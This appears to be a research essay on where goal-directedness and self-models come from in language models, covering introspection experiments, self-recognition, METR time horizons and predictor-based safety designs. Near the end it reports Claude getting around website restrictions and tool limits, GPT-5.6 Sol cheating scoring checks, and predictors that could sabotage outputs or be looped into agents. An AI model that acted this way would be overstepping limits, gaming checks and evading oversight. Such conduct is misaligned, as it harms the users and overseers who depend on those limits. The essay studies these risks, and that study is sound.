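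Supervised fine-tuning can give a model a particular aim, such as staying in service, at least in what it says. The evidence on preference optimization is mixed. Instrumental responses seemed to rise at that stage in Olmo 3, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that most of the suppression of the model's evil persona also happened then. Both findings could be true, because instrumental behaviour doesn't require an evil persona. An employee can hide a delay from the boss without being evil, for example. However, the rise in instrumental responses may not be real.

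Reinforcement learning probably does most to make the pursuit of a goal reliable, and game-playing networks show that it can do so without text. For language models, this is still an inference from results about ability. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-training as a whole also lets models recognise when they are producing the text themselves, which base models can't do. This matters because a system that can't tell its own actions from other people's will have trouble noticing when its own actions aren't working.

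Nobody has yet run the block-tower or maze tests on Olmo 3's checkpoints and corrected for ability at each one, so any claim that goal-directedness appears at a particular stage of training relies on tests that measured something else.

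## Where a model's model of itself comes from

Newborns already have a simple way of telling their own actions from other people's. When something brushes a newborn's cheek, the baby tends to turn towards it with an open mouth, a reflex called rooting. In 1997 Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos compared the touch of an experimenter's finger with that of the baby's own hand. Babies less than a day old rooted almost three times as often to the experimenter's finger.

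Babies may not need any concept of themselves to tell their own touch from someone else's. A baby who touches its own face feels the touch on both its cheek and its hand, while someone else's finger produces only one sensation. A simple circuit could separate the two cases. Babies may also have learned the difference before birth, since fetuses touch their faces in the womb.

By five months, infants can match what they see with what they feel their bodies doing. In 1985 Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson showed infants live video of their own legs beside either video of another infant's legs or an earlier recording of their own. Five-month-olds looked longer at the video that didn't match their movements, even when both videos showed their own legs. They must therefore have used the timing of the movements.

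In the best-known test of self-recognition, a researcher secretly puts a spot of rouge on a child's nose and shows the child a mirror. Most Western children touch their own nose by the age of two, usually after 18 months. But in 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues found that hardly any of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years did so. Kenyan six-year-olds probably know who they are, so failing this test doesn't show that a child lacks a self-model.

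Critics of core knowledge theory complain that it leaves out the self. None of Spelke's six systems represents the infant itself, although an infant has to separate its own movements from everything else that moves. The leg experiment fits the acting position better, because an infant who kept still would have no movements to match. A language model could compare each word with the probability it assigned to that word beforehand, and the words it writes itself are mostly ones it gave a high probability.

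### Four parts of a self-model

What a language model knows about itself has at least four parts, and they need not come from the same training.

| Part | Example | What could teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about itself | Its name is Olmo | Documents or example conversations |
| Its own tendencies | It usually takes the riskier bet | Possibly the same training that created the tendency |
| Its own text | It wrote this reply, and nobody else did | Comparing each word with its own predictions |
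| Its internal states | Something has just altered its activity | Disputed |

The facts in a model's model of itself are the easiest part to explain. Olmo 3's developers taught it about its identity with 290 prompts, and Pangolin's German came from documents. We can infer little from such knowledge about whether a model can examine itself. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned to say so, without inspecting its own architecture.

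### Knowing its own tendencies

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. The training examples didn't describe the choices as risky, but the models later described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained to write insecure code said that its code was insecure.

These models may not have examined themselves. If training turns the Assistant into a gambler, as the persona account suggests, the network will describe a gambler when asked about itself because that is the character it is playing. Lindsey describes a later experiment that fits this explanation. Researchers taught a model to take risks by training only a single vector, a fixed pattern that they added to its internal activity, and this one change also led the model to describe itself as a risk-taker.

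Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models have self-knowledge that an outsider couldn't get. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same data. The first model predicted its answers better than the second did. Siyuan Song and colleagues objected that models generally predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself. In their own tests, they found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would produce.

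In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a comparable advantage without training models to predict themselves. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its answer to a prompt, such as the fifth, without writing the answer first. Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), although Song's objection applies here too.

They also tested whether ordinary supervised fine-tuning could teach self-prediction. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with particular words. When they asked it what the first word of its answer would be, a kind of question not included in this training, it tended to give the word it had learned. So a model can learn to predict itself from examples that don't mention prediction. But a question about the answer to a prompt has to refer to that prompt, so the model may simply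 have produced the word it had learned to associate with the prompt.

### Recognising its own text

To test whether a model treats its own writing differently from other writing, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain it was about each next word. Their measure is entropy:

H = −sum over all possible next words of [p × ln p]

Here p is the probability that the model gives a word, and entropy is measured in nats. If the model gives one word a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely words give 0.69 nats, and two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. If the model's probabilities are right, entropy is also the average surprise of the next word.

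Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower when post-trained models are reading their own text, but comparisons this large can include other differences. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own replies, equivalent to giving one of two words a probability of 0.997, and 1.74 nats on web pages, equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely words. Part of that gap may arise because web pages are harder for any reader to predict than a chatbot's answers.

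In a fairer comparison, five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers, formatted as Assistant replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If authorship made no difference and each set were equally likely to have the lowest entropy, this would happen about once in 3,125 tries (1/5 to the fifth power). One model writing especially predictable prose can't explain the result either, because all five should then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern held when all five models wrote as pirates.

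The effect depends on model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (weights) and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. A fall of 0.4 nats is like narrowing the choice from six equally likely words to four.

Checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B show when in training a model's model of itself appears. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave each checkpoint its own text and text by other models, presented as the Assistant's words, as the user's words, or without chat formatting.

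| Checkpoint | Is entropy lower on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | No |
| After SFT | Only when it appears as the Assistant's words |
| After DPO | Yes, in all three formats |
| After RLVR | Yes, by a wider margin |

It is odd that imitating other authors should teach a model to recognise itself. Part of the answer may be that the model isn't recognising an author at all. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single words to a fixed text and measured how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a line:

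(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the added word, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the word's surprise, −ln p. The value of a was similar for base and post-trained models, so a word that was more surprising than expected made both less certain. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat.

Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.2 and H is 1 nat. A word exactly as surprising as expected leaves the entropy unchanged on web text but lowers it by 30% in chat, where β is −0.3. A word with a surprise of 2 nats raises the entropy by 20% on web text but still lowers it by 10% in chat.

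A model's own text contains few surprises for it, so its confidence can build from word to word. Another model's text usually contains more surprises, which interrupt this buildup. Post-training could therefore produce the effect just by making the model more confident in chat, even if the model doesn't represent who wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that artificially strengthening the model's internal signal for surprise raised its entropy, but they don't think this is the whole explanation.

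### Intentions and slips

Models can also report that some words in their replies weren't theirs. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, which they call prefilling. In one experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

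Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the forced reply. The model then more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. So the model seems to check the word against what it was representing beforehand, much as an infant might compare the leg on the screen with the movement it has just made.

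Asvin G. and Lindsey studied whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can detect words that someone else has put into its answer. When told to think of a food and describe it, the model usually settles on one before writing its first word. If they prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", the model often detected the prefill. They then replaced its stored record of the user's message with the record from a prompt that asked for haggis. The model now treated the opening as its own, even when they made the swap after it had finished the description.

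This explicit check doesn't seem to use the surprise signal. Changing only the part of the record that carried surprise didn't affect the verdict, while changing everything else reproduced the full effect. A model's confidence on its own text is poor evidence that it knows it wrote the text, and its writing may still be affected even if it doesn't say that it wrote the text.

### Injected thoughts

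Lindsey's main experiment tested whether a model can notice changes in its own internal states. To get a pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activity in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and might be doing so now. The prompt didn't mention bread, but on some trials Lindsey added the bread pattern to the model's activity. The model had to say whether it noticed anything.

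With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. It had to report the thought before naming it, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the finished Claude models Lindsey tested reported an injected thought. The injections also didn't make models say yes to unrelated questions. The base models did no better than chance.

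Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that the set-up is unlike anything a model normally encounters. Models also added details that may be purely invented, such as that a thought felt overly intense.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, examined open models to find out what post-training contributes. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. The post-trained version reported about 39% of injections and had no false alarms.

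One might suspect that the finished model had only become more reluctant to say yes. Psychologists separate reluctance from sensitivity with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The base model's d′ is about −0.06, so it has no sensitivity. If post-training had only made the model more reluctant to say yes, its hits would have disappeared along with its false alarms. Even if the finished model's true false-alarm rate were 1%, its d′ would be about 2. Post-training therefore made the model's yes-or-no answers informative about the injections.

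The evidence about stages comes mainly from Olmo 3.1 32B. Macar and colleagues also retrained its SFT checkpoint in several ways, using 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Released DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| DPO on the 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the preferred responses | −13.5 |
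| DPO with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO applied to the base model, without SFT | +8.4 |

So the contrast between better and worse responses seems to matter, rather than the better responses themselves. The subject of the pairs makes little difference, since pairs from any one domain were enough. It isn't clear why contrasts about ordinary questions should help a model report injected thoughts. The ability is also modest, as the released DPO model both detected and named the thought in only 3.5% of trials.

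Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features, which they call gates, make the model answer no by default. Earlier layers contain a very large number of weaker features. An injection activates some of these, and they suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the main gates to their normal activity during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the gates responded much less to injections.

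Finished models may also have learned to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that produces refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. So the usual tests probably underestimate what a model could report.

### What base models can already report

Base models give different results when asked where a change happened than when asked whether one happened. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity while it read one of two sentences, either by switching off random parts of the activity (dropout) or by adding random noise. Neither method added a concept that the model could simply name. All eight models could usually pick the disturbed sentence, and most did so perfectly at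 some strengths of disturbance. They could still answer simple questions about the sentences, so the disturbance hadn't merely biased them toward one option.

The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B could also pick out the disturbed sentence, although it answered at chance when asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed. After SFT, it said yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO then made it say no more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a hidden coin had landed on heads, but didn't lower its sensitivity to the disturbance. SFT was therefore enough to connect the internal signal to a yes-or-no answer for noise, whereas Macar and colleagues needed DPO for injected concepts.

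In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model's reports of a disturbance in its internal activity with what a simple classifier could detect from that activity. Olmo 3 32B read nine sentences, with a strong disturbance injected into its activity during one of them, and had to identify that sentence. After 8.4 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished base model, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

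The classifier scored 37.2% even before pretraining, when the weights were still random. Without any training, the architecture passes a trace of the disturbance on to later words. The model learns how to use that trace to answer a question. However, the result depends on the set-up. When the injection came at a later layer, the finished base model scored only 37.7%.

Text prediction may not explain all of the model's improvement. In Fornasiere and colleagues' tests, Olmo stayed near chance for most of pretraining, and the released base model did better than the last checkpoint of the main run. Between those two points, the model went through midtraining, which included instructions and machine-written reasoning.

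### Did the models have to act?

Olmo could recognise its own text and report injected concepts without learning from its own outputs. SFT was enough for it to treat its own text differently in the Assistant's role, and DPO was enough for it to report injected concepts without false alarms. Both stages used data the model hadn't generated, so they are as consequence-blind as pretraining. The strict version of the acting position, which holds that a self-model needs feedback on one's own actions, is therefore wrong about these two abilities.

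A weaker version of this claim remains possible. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that tighter feedback loops would make models more aware of themselves, and Olmo's advantage on its own text did grow during RLVR, the only stage in which it learned from its own attempts. But RLVR was also the last stage, so the extra training alone could explain the growth. Separating the two explanations would require giving another copy of the model the same amount of additional training on other models' answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey also leave open whether reinforcement learning could produce a different kind of self-recognition from the one they measured.

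The text-prediction position explains models' knowledge of their own facts and tendencies well, and their ability to locate disturbances fairly well. It explains the other abilities less well, since base models neither favoured their own text nor gave useful answers about injected concepts. Unlike pretraining, post-training gives a network a reason to treat one author in its data as special, because it trains the network to produce only the Assistant's words and selects those words for quality as well as likelihood. This training could matter more than whether the model wrote the words.

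The built-in structure that helps here is quite unlike core knowledge, because it doesn't have to include a concept of the self. A random network carries a trace of a disturbance because of how its layers are connected, much as a newborn feels two sensations when it touches its own face because of how its nerves are connected.

### Knowing that, but not what

The sceptics mostly accept that models react to injections but dispute what a correct report shows. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 31.7%, and neither reported one in trials without an injection. But neither named the right concept more than about 14% of the time at any layer.

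The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, and three quarters of Qwen's were "apple". Correct guesses came later in a reply than wrong ones. The researchers also tested Qwen alone with the injection stopped before the reply began. Qwen detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. A model seems to detect that something is unusual first, and then the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word.

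Lederman and Mahowald still call this introspection. They compare it to an influential theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was. But some of the reports just reflected a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

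### Anomaly or self-knowledge?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for introspection. The model's answer must depend on something that isn't available from the input, and the model must represent its own state as a state rather than merely react to it. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large. The program's reports might be perfectly accurate, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

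One earlier line of work fails the first requirement. In that work, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from the input words. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

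Lindsey's experiment meets the first requirement because the text is the same with and without an injection. To test the second, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. These results would make sense if the models detected only that something was unusual.

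Rubin and colleagues have a related worry. If a simple classifier can find the disturbed sentence almost perfectly, a model that finds it may only be detecting an obvious trace. It might still be unable to explain how it reached a conclusion, which is what people usually want from an introspective machine.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a test designed to answer some of these objections. The model sees ten labelled words and must give the label of the word where the researchers injected a concept into its internal activity, or answer "none" if they injected nothing. A bias towards answering yes wouldn't help it choose the right label. Three small models chose correctly 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the labels. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best, and Llama-3.1-8B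 wrongly chose a label in more than a third of the trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads affects whether the model reports a change, while one or two heads in a later layer help select the location. When the researchers combined the first group's activity from an injection at one word with the later heads' activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the second word. Returning the first group to normal suppressed the reports even when the later heads still carried the location. So the answer isn't read directly from the disturbance, as it is in the program that prints a fixed sentence.

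That is a good reply to the objection that the mechanism is trivial, but it doesn't address the result with manipulated prompts. Zou and colleagues did replace one of the ten words with the concept's name, and the models rarely picked it out, but an ordinary word in a list is much less odd than a prompt that declares an obsession.

They also argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. In their view, detecting a change inside oneself is introspection if the report depends on that change and the process is internal. This is reasonable for a model that can tell changes inside itself from changes in what it reads. The models that Singh and colleagues tested couldn't do so reliably, whereas newborns already root differently when touched by their own hand than when touched by somebody else's finger.

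## What each position predicts about when models become agentic

Developers already use language models as agents. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models also sometimes keep going when they should stop. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude working around restrictions on real websites to reach data behind a token or a fee. Claude also used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. The known cases had minimal impact.

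Looking for another method when the first one is blocked is part of being goal-directed. Agency also includes choosing goals, and Claude was presumably working on tasks that people had given it. A useful forecast therefore has to name a component of agency, such as recovering from one's own mistakes or choosing a goal when nobody has assigned one, and give the stage of training and the scale at which it should appear.

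### If agency needs built-in structure

If the nativists are right about agency, a model will get goals of its own only when designers change how it is built, for instance by adding a memory that lasts from one task to the next, or a drive like those Byrnes locates in the brainstem. Reading more text won't produce such goals, however large the model is. Models would then become agentic in steps, and the timing would depend more on design decisions than on the amount of data.

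A nativist can also explain any agency that appears during reinforcement learning, because the training already supplies a reward. To make this forecast distinct, researchers would have to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of acting. They could train two copies of a model on pairs of better and worse attempts at the same long tasks, one copy on its own attempts and the other on a different model's. If a model needs only a signal that favours some outcomes, the copies should become about equally goal-directed. If it has to learn from its own behaviour, the copy trained on its own attempts should become more goal-directed.

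### If text is enough

The text-prediction view predicts that the components of agency already exist in base models and grow with model size and with the amount of text about people pursuing goals. A prompt should be able to bring them out before any post-training. Prompting has already brought out helpfulness in a 2021 experiment mentioned by Marks and colleagues, in which Amanda Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations in its prompt. Prompting should bring out persistence too, so a base model should try more repairs after reading the log of an engineer who tried six than after reading the log of one who gave up.

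The content of the pretraining text should also affect which goals appear. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reply with an unfinished thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a common goal of runaway AI in stories. Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

Marks and colleagues think models might become less like personas if developers train them for work unlike anything a person does, such as reading industrial sensors directly or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Text contains few characters who do such work, so models would have little to copy. If models became goal-directed in these jobs as readily as in office work, copying characters would be a poor explanation of why they did.

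### If acting is needed

If models have to act to become agentic, they should become more so with more reinforcement learning, and especially with longer attempts. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. A thousand steps of practice will contain about ten mistakes, whether the developer divides the steps into 200 attempts of five or five attempts of 200. But after a mistake, the model has on average only two steps left in the short attempts and about a hundred in the long ones, so only the long attempts give it much chance to learn how to recover.

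This position also implies that agency will be strongest where developers can check success automatically. There is some evidence that models' capabilities are uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Designing a good evaluation is hard even for someone who is trying, so the poor designs may have nothing to do with goal-directedness.

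| Position | What agency should follow | Early sign | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in structure | Changes in design, added drives | Models start choosing their own goals soon after a design change | Train two models on the same data, only one of them with the change | An ordinary Transformer that has learned only from text returns to its goal after interruptions |
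| Text prediction | Size of the base model, content of its text | A base model persists when its prompt is a record of persistent work | Compare base models of several sizes, with several prompts, and adjust for ability | Larger base models gain ability but use no more of it, whatever the prompt |
| Acting and feedback | Amount of reinforcement learning, length of attempts | Models get better at recovering from their own mistakes than from other models' | Give copies of a model the same number of practice steps, in short or long attempts | Copies that only imitate recordings recover just as well |

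### Testing four checkpoints

Suppose a developer has kept the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of one model and wants to know where its goal-directedness came from. In the main test, each checkpoint is given a set of small programs to repair. The developer also tests the parts of this task separately (finding the fault, writing a fix, reading the test results), as Everitt and colleagues did with blocks, to estimate each checkpoint's achievable success rate. A model acting at random repairs none of the programs, so goal-directedness is the actual success rate divided by the achievable one.

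Each checkpoint also needs something of its own:

- **Base:** The developer writes the task as a record for the model to continue, tries several prompts and keeps the best result, because the aim is to find out what text prediction can supply.
- **SFT:** The developer repeats the test with the model playing somebody other than the Assistant. If the persistence disappears, it belonged to the character.
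- **DPO:** The preferred responses may have been shorter or more confident, so the developer checks whether the model now stops sooner.
- **RLVR:** The developer starts the model halfway through a task, just after a mistake. Sometimes the mistake is the model's own and sometimes another model's. The developer also checks whether it repairs the program or cheats the tests.

Self-recognition would be a poor substitute for these tests, because Olmo 3 began to treat its own text differently after SFT, before it received any feedback on its actions.

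The table shows two patterns the developer might find, with invented numbers. The success rates are identical in both.

| Checkpoint | Programs repaired | Pattern A: achievable | Pattern A: goal-directedness | Pattern B: achievable | Pattern B: goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12% | 15% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.20 |
| SFT | 24% | 30% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.40 |
| DPO | 28% | 35% | 0.80 | 70% | 0.40 |
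| RLVR | 68% | 80% | 0.85 | 80% | 0.85 |

In pattern A, the base model already used most of its ability, and later training mainly increased that ability. This favours the text-prediction position. A larger base model might then pursue goals as soon as it had the skills, so the developer should test the next base model before any post-training and pay close attention to the text it is trained on.

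In pattern B, the base model repaired 12% of the programs, although it could have repaired 60%. Most of the change came during reinforcement learning, and that timing favours the acting position. The developer could not then rely much on reassuring results from the base model, and should test the model often during that stage.

The extra training alone could explain the change in pattern B, as it could Olmo's growing advantage on its own text. The developer could test this by training another copy of the DPO checkpoint to imitate a different model's successful repairs for just as long. If that copy also reached 0.85, learning from its own attempts wasn't necessary for the model to reach that score. Neither pattern is evidence about architecture, because all four checkpoints have the same one.

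The developer would also need a lot of data. With 100 programs, a success rate of 12% has a margin of error of about six points, so the base model's goal-directedness in pattern A could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2. Easier programs would help, because a ratio of two small numbers is very unstable.

### Why onset can look sudden or smooth

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. As GPT-3 models got larger, their ability to add numbers seemed to appear suddenly when they got credit only for completely correct answers, but it improved steadily when they got partial credit for correct digits.

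The same thing can happen with long tasks, for example when the chance of a mistake on each step halves from one checkpoint to the next and a single mistake ruins the task.

| Checkpoint | Success on one step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 97.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 98.75% | 53% | 55 steps |
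| 5 | 99.4% | 73% | 111 steps |

The last column doubles from each checkpoint to the next. The model seems to change little after the second checkpoint if we look only at single steps, but the 50-step task alone would suggest that it became an agent between the second checkpoint and the fourth.

Reinforcement learning can make a tendency look sudden too. In the earlier example, the model tried another approach after 2% of its failures before training and 90% afterward. If each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.5, the rate reaches 13% after five rounds, 54% after ten and 90% after fifteen. The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line from the start, so a developer could have predicted the increase, but only with enough tests. At the beginning, 20 trials would have a 67% chance of showing no second attempts.

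Some jumps may still be real. A model that happens to find a way to cheat a check may soon cheat every time. Researchers can test whether a jump is real by measuring the probability the model gives to the action, as well as whether it takes the action. If the probability also rises sharply between two closely spaced checkpoints, the scoring didn't cause the jump.

### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents resembles the last column of that table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, lets the model attempt it six times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

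P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b × log t)))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are the values that best fit the model's results. The horizon is the t at which the probability is 0.5, which occurs when a = b × log t.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks because the earlier set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Faisal reports The Information's figures, according to which the horizon is about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year.

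METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Models are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete, so a horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model works on its own for a week. A long task, in METR's sense, is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems. A model that gave up at the first failure couldn't complete such a task, so a long horizon implies some goal-directedness on assigned tasks. A model with a short horizon may also be goal-directed, since it may be trying hard and failing. Because the tasks come with a clear goal and usually an automatic check, we can learn almost nothing from the horizon about what a model would pursue if nobody assigned it a goal.

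METR (2026) couldn't get a clean measurement of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it scored the model's cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model that cheats may be pursuing the goal of passing the check very effectively while neglecting its user's goal, so neither figure measures how goal-directed the model is until someone specifies the goal.

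The time-horizon scale can also make progress look sudden. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a small improvement in the lower range could look like a leap. The trend over time is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

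Supporters of the acting position might point out that the trend sped up as developers increased reinforcement learning. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, but notes that large increases in reinforcement learning did not produce very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, shows no slowdown yet. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more capable. To learn whether it also makes them use more of their capability, researchers would have to adjust for ability at each point on the curve, as in the checkpoint example.

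### Keeping prediction apart from agency

Some researchers hope to get useful work from very capable models that never become agents. Their proposals rely on pretraining being consequence-blind, so it doesn't reward a model for steering events.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggest treating a language model as a predictor of what exists in the world and giving it a context in which useful text is likely. For example, a user could write the title page of a safety paper dated a few years in the future and let the model predict the rest, which would provide research help from a system that has no goals.

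Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out a serious danger, which is that a good predictor will take into account who might have written the paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems write 1% of such papers, and that a paper is brilliant with a probability of 0.5 if an AI wrote it and 0.001 if a person did. Given that the paper is brilliant, the probability that an AI wrote it is

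(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

If a model is asked for a paper far beyond what people can write, it will mostly predict what a powerful AI would write. If that AI would slip something harmful into the paper, the predicted paper will contain it too. Hubinger and colleagues recommend using contexts that make a human author more likely and asking for work not too far beyond what people can do.

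They also worry about predictions that affect what they predict. Suppose depositors trust a model that forecasts bank runs. If it announces a 20% chance, they stay calm and a run happens 20% of the time. If it announces 99%, they panic and a run happens 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average penalty is 0.50 for the 20% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast. A model that learned from the results of its own forecasts could therefore lower its penalty by causing panics, while one that learned only from old records could not. The proposal thus depends on keeping the model's own influence out of its training data.

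In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence like "this drug is safe" as something a person wrote, possibly for money, and estimate separately whether the drug is safe. A model that continues human text can pick up the writer's aims along with the facts, and they hope to avoid this by having the system explain what people say instead of imitating it. They would use it for research and as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's proposed action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

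The main objection to both proposals is that a good enough predictor of agents can be turned into an agent. A user could ask which action a skilled engineer would take next to reach some goal, carry it out, add the result to the prompt and ask again. This loop would pursue the goal and adjust to setbacks, even though the predictor itself would still have no goal. Bengio's guardrail could be used the same way, because it has to predict what agents will do in order to judge whether their actions are harmful.

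How much this matters depends partly on which pattern the developer in the earlier example found. In pattern B, a model without reinforcement learning pursues goals only weakly even with the best prompt, so leaving out that training would be a considerable safeguard. In pattern A, a base model uses 80% of its ability once the prompt calls for persistence, so a developer who wanted a pure predictor would also have to control who can prompt the model and what tools they can connect to it.
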